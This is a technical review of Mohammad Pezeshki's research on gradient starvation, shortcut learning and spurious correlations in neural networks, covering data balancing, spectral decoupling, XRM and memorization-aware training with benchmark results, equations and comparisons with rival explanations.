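# Mohammad Pezeshki's research on gradient starvation, shortcut learning and spurious correlations

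## Spurious correlations, how they are measured, and Pezeshki's route to the problem

Mohammad Pezeshki is a machine-learning researcher who trained at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and then worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Much of Pezeshki's research deals with neural networks that score well when labeling new images or text similar to their training examples, but do badly on a particular subset because they rely on a pattern that happened to accompany the right label in training. Pezeshki and co-authors have studied why ordinary training produces such networks and how to train networks that make fewer of these errors.

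A standard example uses CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 faces in the training set are of blond men. A classifier that got every woman right and called every man "not blond" would make 1,387 mistakes, so it would be 99.15% accurate over the whole set despite getting every blond man wrong.

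This works because sex predicts hair colour in CelebA, where 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. A feature is a pattern in the input that a model can use to predict the label. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. The hair itself is the core feature, since its link to the label holds in any set of photographs. Shortcut learning means relying on a spurious feature because it is easy to learn and works on the training data.

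To measure the damage, researchers divide the data into groups. Each group contains all examples that share a class (here blond or not blond) and an attribute (here male or female), so CelebA has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy depends on each group's share of the data. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, the same imagined classifier would have an average accuracy of 75% instead of 99.15%. A difference like this in group proportions between the training data and the data a model is later used on is a distribution shift.

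Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training examples, which does little to prevent the problem. For a classifier, the loss is usually cross-entropy. The network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the right label receives probability *p*, the loss on that example is −log *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and approaches zero as *p* approaches 1. Blond men make up only 0.85% of CelebA's training examples, so the average loss can get very low before the network learns anything useful about them.

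### GroupDRO and the benchmarks

A large network corrects nearly all of those 1,387 mistakes during training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet50, a common image network, on CelebA until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, with 99.9% accuracy even on the worst group. On new faces, its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The network had most likely memorized many of the rare faces, which lowers the training loss but doesn't help it classify new faces.

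Their remedy was GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, $\max_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. ERM instead minimizes $\sum_g (n_g/n)\,L_g$, where $n_g/n$ is each group's share of the data, so small groups have little effect on the total. In practice, GroupDRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. It therefore requires a group label for every training example.

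On its own, GroupDRO did no better than ERM on CelebA, and both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Once a network fits every training example, the loss is near zero in all groups, so the worst group provides no further training signal. GroupDRO helped only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for GroupDRO and 37.8% for ERM, though GroupDRO's average accuracy was about two points lower. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for GroupDRO and 25.0% for ERM.

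Four other datasets recur in this literature:

- Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built, pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must tell whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" tend to go with contradiction.
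- CivilComments contains online comments that a model must sort into toxic and non-toxic, with mentions of identities such as race or religion as the attribute. Slides on the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, put standard training at 92.6% on average and 69.2% on non-toxic comments that mention Black people.
- Colored MNIST tints images of handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in training and misleads at test time.

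The smallest group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. The data balancing paper that Pezeshki co-wrote lists these images as landbirds on water, because its table of counts swaps the two kinds of bird and the two backgrounds throughout. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give the correct labels. The error does not affect worst-group accuracy, which does not depend on what the groups are called.

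### Data balancing as a baseline

If the problem comes from imbalanced data, the simplest thing to try is balancing the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky, Pezeshki and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested how well this works by comparing four baselines. Two of them subsample, discarding examples at random until every class, or every group, is as small as the smallest one. The other two reweight, keeping all the data but drawing rare examples more often, so that each training step uses, on average, equal numbers from every class or every group.

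In CelebA, group subsampling keeps 1,387 faces from each of the four groups, 5,548 in all, and discards about 97% of the data. Half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women are blond, so sex no longer predicts hair colour. Class subsampling keeps 24,267 blond faces and as many others. This raises blond men from 0.85% to 2.9% of the data, but sex remains a good predictor because about 65% of the women and 11% of the men in the reduced set are blond. Class subsampling has the advantage of needing no group labels.

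The authors compared these baselines with ERM, GroupDRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), a method that trains a network briefly, then trains a second network on data in which the examples the first one misclassified are repeated many times. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They then picked the best model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, data held back for choosing between models. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

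| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
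| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling comes within 1.7 points of GroupDRO, and a pass through its training data takes about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for GroupDRO. Class reweighting beats JTT by 2.1 points. Many of the individual gaps are smaller than the noise (GroupDRO's score on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 3.4 points), so the experiment supports the claim that these simple baselines do about as well as GroupDRO and JTT, but not that they do better. The authors advise against only one baseline, class subsampling, which did worse than ERM on average, perhaps because randomly discarding examples can remove most of an already tiny group.

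In the ERM row, plain training reaches 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 41.1% and 60.0% in the default runs by Sagawa and colleagues. They also tuned ERM, over a narrower range of settings, but reached only 47.8% and 63.7%. A good part of the gap that special methods had appeared to close therefore seems to have come from differences in tuning.

MultiNLI is the exception to the main result. GroupDRO scores 78.0% there, against 69.6% for the next best method, and its overall lead comes entirely from this dataset. Over the other three, group subsampling averages 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the spurious correlation in MultiNLI is too mild for balancing to be worthwhile. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features anyway, and subsampling down to the smallest group discards about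 96% of the examples from which it could learn them. Lost data cannot be the full explanation, since group subsampling discards a similar share of CelebA and does well. Discarding data helps much more in CelebA because it removes a correlation that dominates the dataset.

All of these scores depend on a validation set with group labels, even for methods that use no group labels in training. When the authors chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10.4 points (group subsampling) and 24.4 points (class subsampling). GroupDRO lost 14.9 points and ERM 15.6. Group labels matter far less in training, where the best method that uses them scores 4.3 points higher than the best that does not. The dependence on validation labels is probably the paper's most consequential finding, because a practitioner who does not know what the spurious feature is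 cannot label a validation set for it, and so cannot reach these scores. XRM, a later method that Pezeshki co-developed, tries to infer the missing labels.

Subsampling and reweighting are nearly interchangeable in short training runs but give different results in long ones. The best group-reweighted CelebA model stopped training after seeing only about 44% of the majority examples. Linear theory suggests why longer training matters. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without regularization (any device, such as a weight penalty or early stopping, that keeps a model from fitting the data too closely) converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest to that boundary determine where it lies. Subsampling can remove those examples, but reweighting does not change which ones they are. Deep networks showed a consistent pattern. When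 only weakly regularized models were allowed, group reweighting lost 12 points, GroupDRO 10.3 and group subsampling 1.5.

A small artificial problem in the same paper illustrates the mechanism. The inputs contain a core feature that agrees with the label perfectly, a spurious feature with a correlation of 0.8, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature is four times as large as the core feature, so a model learns it faster. A model trained with ERM used the spurious feature to classify the majority and the noise to memorize the minority, and it failed on new minority examples. After group subsampling, the model relied on the core feature.

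Of the methods compared, group subsampling got the best score on Waterbirds, using just 224 of its photographs. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a very large image collection, which must have helped, but the authors still concluded that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods waste most of their data. They also asked whether these benchmarks represent a real problem and whether they leave room to improve on simple balancing. Any later method that reports gains on them needs to be compared with these baselines.

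### Career and early work

Pezeshki's personal page, written during the doctorate, lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Tehran Polytechnic and a master's in computer science from the Université de Montréal. Pezeshki then did a doctorate at the same university and at Mila, under Guillaume Lajoie and Yoshua Bengio. Pezeshki was publishing from Montréal by November 2015 and still listed Mila as an affiliation in 2021 on the data balancing paper, which came out of an internship at FAIR's Montréal office, and later took a post at FAIR. The bibliography *Mohammad Pezeshki* lists at least 25 papers between 2013 and 2025. The collaboration with Youbi Idrissi and Lopez-Paz has continued, and Mila's list of ICLR 2026 papers includes one on pretraining language models by the three of them and others.

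Pezeshki's early papers are about making networks train well and do not address spurious features. In *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2015) removed or replaced one component at a time in a network that learns from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples. The lateral connections between its encoding and decoding halves mattered most, followed by the noise injected into its layers. An improved version misclassified 1.0% of handwritten digits when trained with only 100 labels.

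*Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2016) introduced a training method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. During training, randomly chosen units keep their previous value for a step. The method cut the error of a character-level language model from 1.36 to 1.25 bits per character. *Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2017) used a convolutional network without recurrence. It misidentified 18.2% of phonemes on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded speech, compared with 18.4% and 18.6% for the recurrent baselines, and it trained 2.5 times faster.

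By 2018 Pezeshki had moved from designing networks to studying the mathematics of how they learn, in a paper with Remi Tachet des Combes and others. The paper's abstract, on Mila's website, introduces the term "gradient starvation".

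## Gradient starvation: how one learned feature stops others from being learned

Gradient descent adjusts each weight of a network in proportion to its effect on the loss. In a two-class problem, let the label be $y=+1$ or $-1$ and the network's logit be $\hat y$. The margin $m=y\hat y$ is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. That factor is 0.5 at $m=0$ and about 0.007 at $m=5$, so an example with a margin of 5 has about 75 times less influence on the weights than one on which the network is undecided.

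Gradient starvation is the loss of training signal for other predictive features once a network has learned a strong one. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. Once a network has learned to use the background, those images have large margins and produce almost no gradient, so the network learns little more from them about the bird. The remaining 5% still produce a gradient, but a large network can memorize them, which Pezeshki's later work treats as a second reason why learning stops.

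Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for a simple case. Every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction $q$ of them also contains another. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the authors proved that an input containing only the rarer feature then gets a probability of at most

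$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{q}}.$$

If 10% of the examples have the rarer feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72%.

They also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs and trained a network on them. The network correctly classified all test photographs altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to frequency, since brightness separates the classes in every training picture and whiskers are visible in fewer. But brightness is also far easier to extract than whiskers, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

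### The theory

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues turned the observation into a general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They study very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights move so little in training that the logits are nearly a linear function of them. The linear approximation is $\hat{\mathbf y}=\Phi_0\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the changes in the weights and $\Phi_0$ holds the derivative of each example's logit with respect to each weight at the start of training.

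Multiplying each row of $\Phi_0$ by its example's label gives a matrix $Y\Phi_0$, which the singular value decomposition $Y\Phi_0=USV^\top$ splits into perpendicular directions. Each row of $V^\top$ is one of these directions and is called a feature. The diagonal entry $s_j$ of $S$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $U$ gives the amount of that feature in each example. A feature in this sense is a statistical direction and may not correspond to anything a person would name, such as a background.

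The network's response to the features is $\mathbf z=U^\top Y\hat{\mathbf y}$, and $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger leaves the trained network using feature $j$ less.

To find out when this happens, the authors give each example a variable $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and rewrite the minimization over weights as a maximization over these variables (the dual problem). At the optimum, $\alpha_i=1/(1+e^{m_i})$, which is the gradient factor from above, so $\alpha_i$ measures how much training signal example $i$ still provides. With ordinary weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, and a learning rate $\eta$, the variables follow

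$$\dot\alpha=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\,US^2U^\top\right).$$

The logarithm acts on each example separately, but the matrix $US^2U^\top$ generally has nonzero off-diagonal entries, which make the training signal of one example depend on the others.

Theorem 2 of the paper treats the case of two examples and two features. Each example consists almost entirely of one feature, plus a small amount $\delta$ of the other. The off-diagonal entry is then $\delta\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,(s_1^2-s_2^2)$, which is zero if the features are equally strong or never occur together. If feature 1 is stronger, the theorem gives $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2)<0$, so feature 1 starves feature 2. The proof covers a two-class task in the linear regime, with weak coupling and little weight decay. Pezeshki and his co-authors argue, without proof, that the same reasoning applies to each pair of features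 in larger problems.

### Spectral decoupling

Weight decay favours strong features. A response of $z_j$ costs $z_j^2/s_j^2$ under it, because a strong feature produces a large logit from small weights. Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits themselves, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{\mathbf y}\|^2$, under which the same response costs $z_j^2$ whatever the feature's strength. In the equation for $\alpha$, the matrix $US^2U^\top$ becomes $US^2S^{-2}U^\top$. The strengths cancel, $UU^\top$ is the identity matrix, and what remains is

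$$\dot\alpha=\eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\right).$$

Each example now follows its own equation. This step works without the two-feature assumption, but only if there are at least as many weights as examples, because otherwise $UU^\top$ is not the identity.

Without a penalty, an example's margin can grow without limit, but spectral decoupling makes it settle where $\lambda m=1/(1+e^{m})$. For $\lambda=0.1$, this margin is about 1.6, and the gradient factor there is still 0.16. Every example ends up with the same margin, which became central to a rival explanation of why the method works.

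### Experiments

The simplest test uses two crescent-shaped clusters of points in a plane. When the crescents overlap horizontally, a small network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. Moving them apart just enough for a straight line to separate them makes the network ignore the vertical axis and learn a nearly straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary, but spectral decoupling did.

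Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues slightly altered test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to increase the network's error as much as possible. Accuracy on the altered images was 30.1% with standard training and 67.7% with spectral decoupling, while accuracy on clean images was about 93% with both. This attack uses the network's gradients to choose the alterations. Spectral decoupling's penalty on logits also changes those gradients, so part of the gain could come from a weaker attack. Testing with attacks that do not use gradients would help to settle this.

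In their version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% at test time. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% for ERM and 68.4% for spectral decoupling. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which compares the two environments to find features that predict equally well in both, reached 67.1%. Spectral decoupling was trained on the pooled data, without information about which environment each example came from. However, Pezeshki and his colleagues tuned every method on the test environment, which is impossible in practice, and they describe the result as a probe of how far the method can control what a network learns.

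They also tested the networks on blank images with only the misleading colour. ERM and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour, while IRM scored 49.6%, close to guessing. ERM's predictions on these images had near-total confidence, but spectral decoupling's did not, so with spectral decoupling a digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues explain the idea with a thought experiment from earlier work about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but only chess carries over to games without arrows. Methods such as IRM need several books with different markings. The researchers point out that a single book already contains the information needed to learn chess, but the training signal disappears once the network follows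 the arrows. In their view, the arrows do no harm in themselves, and the problem is "not learning to play chess".

This is a more modest aim than removing the spurious feature. Spectral decoupling cannot distinguish arrows from chess, and it helps only if using more features is better than using few. Pezeshki and his coauthors acknowledge that starvation can be useful when training and test data are alike, because a network that ignores weak features is less likely to overfit.

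On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% with ERM to 83.2% with spectral decoupling, while average accuracy fell by three points. GroupDRO, which uses group labels in training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%. This version of spectral decoupling pulls logits towards a target value instead of zero, and both the target and the penalty strength differ by class, so there are four settings to tune. Tuning alone may explain much of the gain, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% on the same dataset with a tuned ERM baseline, though in a different setup.

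### Rival explanations and independent tests

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, accept that spectral decoupling works but explain it differently. Their example resembles the artificial problem in the balancing paper. It has a core feature that always predicts the label, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 dimensions of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right, even after tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

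Puli and colleagues argue that the cause is the same tendency towards the widest margin that undermines reweighting in long training runs. The boundary with the widest margin also achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. A large shortcut needs only a small weight, and the model can fit the few exceptions through noise. They proved that this combination can need smaller weights than relying on the core feature. They also proved that if a linear model with fewer weights than examples has the same margin on every example, it must be using only the core feature. Spectral decoupling pushes margins towards equality, and three other losses they designed to do the same also helped.

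They object to the starvation theory because Theorem 2 assumes that different examples have almost nothing in common, whereas examples in their data share a large shortcut. Spectral decoupling still reached 100% test accuracy on this data. The cancellation argument does not cover this case either, because the model has 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Equal margins are therefore the better explanation here. In very wide networks the two accounts are compatible, since the decoupled equations also lead to equal margins.

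The same paper provides an independent test on the standard benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. It includes JTT, the train-twice method from the balancing experiments, for comparison.

| Method | Group labels in validation | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| JTT | Yes | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
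| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| ERM | No | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | No | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

The lower half, where Puli and colleagues chose settings without group labels, matters more for practice. They used average accuracy over the classes instead, and spectral decoupling still beat ERM by 7 to 13 points. The penalty again had separate settings for each class. ERM's score on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, much as spectral decoupling does, which would explain why a well-tuned ERM baseline can be so hard to beat.

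Controlling margins does not always remove the shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that with a very strong penalty, spectral decoupling gives a linear network the same decision boundary as training with squared error. This happens because the cross-entropy loss is close to $\log 2-m/2$ when logits are tiny, so adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$ makes it a squared error around the target margin $1/(2\lambda)$. Squared error still favours features shared by large clusters of examples, as long as the examples within a cluster vary. A shortcut that dominates the data can therefore survive even when no margin is large. The proof assumes linear networks and idealized clusters, though a small nonlinear network behaved the same way in a two-dimensional test.

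Another criticism is that the strength $s_j$ mixes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, with its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. When they varied them separately, networks could rely more on a feature that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time, if the less reliable feature was 64 times as large. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images, a network relied more on a large circle than on a small square even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

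Hermann and colleagues found little such bias in linear models and proved that it is absent under their assumptions. This seems to contradict the linear example of Puli and colleagues, but differences in the data probably explain why. The proof assumes very little variation within each class, which Lim and colleagues consider risky for real data, while the example of Puli and colleagues contains plenty of noise that a model can use to memorize exceptions.

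### Language models

Researchers have since applied the term to language models, often to describe a different mechanism. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) examines why transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn punctuation and other local patterns before they learn which earlier line of code defines a variable. A transformer divides its attention among earlier tokens (pieces of text), and the gradient that reaches a token's attention score is proportional to the attention the token already gets. If a semicolon gets nearly all the attention, the variable's definition gets almost no gradient, even while the loss is high. In the 2021 theory, by contrast, the gradient fades because the loss on an example is already low.

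In a small transformer trained on artificial code, blocking the gradients from syntax tokens made the model learn variable references sooner, and adding noise to the variables' gradients delayed it. This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning compete in that setting. The evidence for larger models is less direct. Zhao and Du fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with an added loss that directs attention to the right definition. Its accuracy at filling in missing Python variables rose from 33.5% to 36.2%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The added loss helped, but this doesn't show that starvation held the model back during its original training.

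*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term "gradient starvation" to fine-tuning, where common words supply most of the gradient and may crowd out rare but important ones. In *The Depth Delusion* (2026), the term refers to weak gradients in the early layers of very deep transformers, a problem unrelated to competition between features.

### Epoch-wise double descent

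Features can also be learned at different speeds without starving each other. *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) uses these different speeds to explain epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. In such cases, following the usual advice to stop training when test error starts to rise means stopping before the second fall.

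Their model consists of a teacher and a student, both linear. The teacher generates labels from random inputs $\mathbf z$ and adds noise. The student sees the inputs only after a fixed matrix $F$ has stretched some directions and shrunk others, $\mathbf x=F^\top\mathbf z$, and it learns by gradient descent on squared error. It learns the stretched directions quickly and the shrunken ones slowly. When the labels are scaled to have variance 1, the test error is

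$$\tfrac12(1+Q-2R),$$

where $R$ measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's and $Q$ measures their size. The authors derived formulas for both quantities over the course of training, using a method from statistical physics.

The student first learns the real pattern in the fast features, and the error falls. It then fits noise with those same features, so $Q$ grows and the error rises. Meanwhile it is still learning the slow features, and once these contribute enough to $R$, the error falls again. In the main example, the fast directions are stretched 100 times as much as the slow ones. The paper describes the fast features as learned 100 times faster, although its formulas multiply training time by the square of the stretch, which implies a factor of 10,000. With a stretch ratio of 100,000, the student practically never learns the slow features, so the error does not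 fall a second time.

To compare this with a deep network, Pezeshki and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomized, and averaged the results over 50 runs. With little weight decay, test error fell, rose and fell again. With a moderate amount, it fell and then rose, and with a large amount, the network did not overfit. The linear model shows the same three patterns. The match is only qualitative, and the experiment did not measure which features ResNet-18 learned quickly or slowly, so the results support the explanation but do not confirm that the same mechanism operates in ResNet-18. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest studying the case in which fast features bring the training loss so close to zero that learning the slow ones becomes practically impossible, which is where gradient starvation would occur.

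## Training for groups that are unlabelled, rare or missing

Data balancing and spectral decoupling both score best when the groups are labelled, at least in the validation set. From 2023, Pezeshki and co-authors worked on harder cases, in which the groups are unlabelled, the network memorizes the exceptions, or a group has few or no training examples.

### XRM: inferring groups from held-out mistakes

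Earlier methods for finding groups, such as JTT, rely on the mistakes of a briefly trained network. Training has to stop at the right time, because a network that trains for too long memorizes the exceptions and no longer gets them wrong. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) shows that on Waterbirds such a pipeline reaches a worst-group accuracy of 79% if the first network stops at the right time, and 68% without early stopping. Finding that time requires a validation set with group labels, the information the pipeline is supposed to supply.

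XRM (Cross-Risk Minimization) splits the training set into two random halves and trains a "twin" network on each. Every example is new to one of the twins, so that twin cannot have memorized it. If that twin gets the example wrong, the example probably contradicts a pattern that most of the data follow.

Ordinary training would make the twins too accurate for this purpose. ERM gets more than half of the smallest Waterbirds group right, so the twins' mistakes would miss much of it. XRM therefore pushes the twins towards the spurious feature by altering the training labels. At each step, it looks at the prediction for each example from the twin that did not train on it, and replaces the label with the predicted class with probability

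$$\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $p$ is the confidence of the prediction and $K$ is the number of classes. For two classes this equals $2p-1$, so a wrong prediction at 0.9 confidence flips the label with probability 0.8, while one at 0.5 never does. Once the twins start to rely on the background, a waterbird on land is likely to get the label "landbird", and training on that label strengthens the reliance. The paper calls this an "echo chamber". Ideally, the twins end up right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example.

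XRM chooses settings such as the learning rate by keeping the pair of twins with the most flipped labels at the end of training. On Waterbirds, this count closely tracks the final classifier's worst-group accuracy. XRM then applies a cross-mistake rule, which puts an example in one environment if either twin gets the example's original label wrong, and in the other if both get it right. Each combination of environment and class is a group, so a two-class problem has four groups. The rule also works on validation examples, so a method such as GroupDRO can use the inferred groups both for training and for choosing its own settings.

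Group labels in the validation set matter because the usual substitute, accuracy on the worst class, can be misleading. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that another method lost a lot of accuracy on CelebA when its settings had to be chosen by worst-class accuracy. Most validation examples of one class fit the spurious correlation, so the chosen settings favoured the majority group.

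The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for GroupDRO with training groups from each of three sources. The final test always uses groups defined by human labels.

| Dataset | Classes only | XRM | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 69.7 | 10.1 |

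For the first four datasets, the paper states averages of 67.3% without group labels (the figures in its table average 67.7%), 80.4% with XRM and 80.6% with human labels. Over all seven datasets in the paper, XRM averages 78.1% and human labels 70.1%, but XRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Over the other six, human labels are about half a point ahead. On Colored MNIST, the human labels only record which of the two training environments a digit came from. Colour predicts the label well in both environments, so neither isolates the digits with the unusual colour, whereas XRM does.

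XRM's inferred groups do not work well with every training method. With group subsampling, they gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1% for human labels. Reweighting with the same inferred groups gave 72.2%, so the groups were usable and the low accuracy probably came from the data that subsampling discards. XRM's lead over rival methods is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. The paper calls JTT, at 58.9%, the second-best method without group labels, but its own table includes BAM, a method that amplifies a network's bias to find the minority, at 79.8%.

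The environments XRM infers can differ from the ones people would choose. In a test on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, XRM largely separated paintings of houses from sketches of houses but put every dog in the same environment. A standard method for learning across environments still reached 77.3% accuracy on the worst environment with XRM's split, compared with 77.7% with the human split and 71.6% with a random split.

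### When XRM fails

XRM relies on the spurious feature being the one a network learns fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues use four versions of Colored MNIST to show what happens when this is false. In two, the digit's shape is the core feature and colour is spurious. In the other two, the roles are reversed. A network learns colour faster than shape in all four, so the assumption fails when colour is the core feature. The spurious feature agrees with the label for only 10% of test digits. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in the pooled training data, followed by test accuracy.

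| Core feature | Shape agrees | Colour agrees | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have statistically identical training data, and so do the last two. The versions within a pair differ only in which correlation stays the same across environments, and pooling the environments erases that difference. No method can determine from the pooled data whether to rely on shape or colour, which is an example of a general impossibility result from earlier work. XRM wins when the core feature is the harder one to learn and loses when it is the easier one, so anyone using it has to know or guess which case applies.

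XRM's score of 57% in the second row is hard to explain. Shape is right for only one test digit in ten there, so a classifier that relies on shape enough to score 71% in the first row should score about 15%. Something besides the pooled training data, perhaps the choice of settings, must have differed between the runs. The impossibility argument does not depend on these numbers.

### MAT: when memorization does the damage

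The twins can also help train a classifier directly, without any groups, as in memorization-aware training (MAT). *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) derives this method from an analysis of how memorization and spurious features interact.

Their model, like the artificial problem in the data balancing paper, has a core feature, a larger spurious feature and noise. The spurious feature has scale $\gamma$ and depends on an attribute that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ in training and 0.5 at test time. The noise has $d$ dimensions and standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$. They call these dimensions example-specific features because they identify individual examples. In a photograph of a cow on grass, the three parts would be the cow, the grass and the incidental pixels.

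With $\rho=0.9$ and no noise, a network first learns the spurious feature and gets 90% of the examples right. The other 10% still have a high loss, and only the core feature predicts their labels, so the network shifts to that feature and does well on new data. With noise, the network memorizes the 10% instead, which removes the signal for learning the core feature that remained after gradient starvation.

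A theorem makes this precise for a linear model as weight decay shrinks towards zero and the number of training examples, $n$, grows. The model fits the training data perfectly with or without noise. Without noise, its prediction on a new example matches the true label with probability approaching 1. With noise, the prediction matches the spurious attribute with probability approaching 1, provided that

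$$d\gg\log n \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma\gg\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of majority examples. The first condition makes the noise in different examples nearly perpendicular, so the model can memorize one without disturbing the others. The second ensures that the model learns the spurious feature first. A spurious correlation therefore need not cause failure by itself, at least in this setting.

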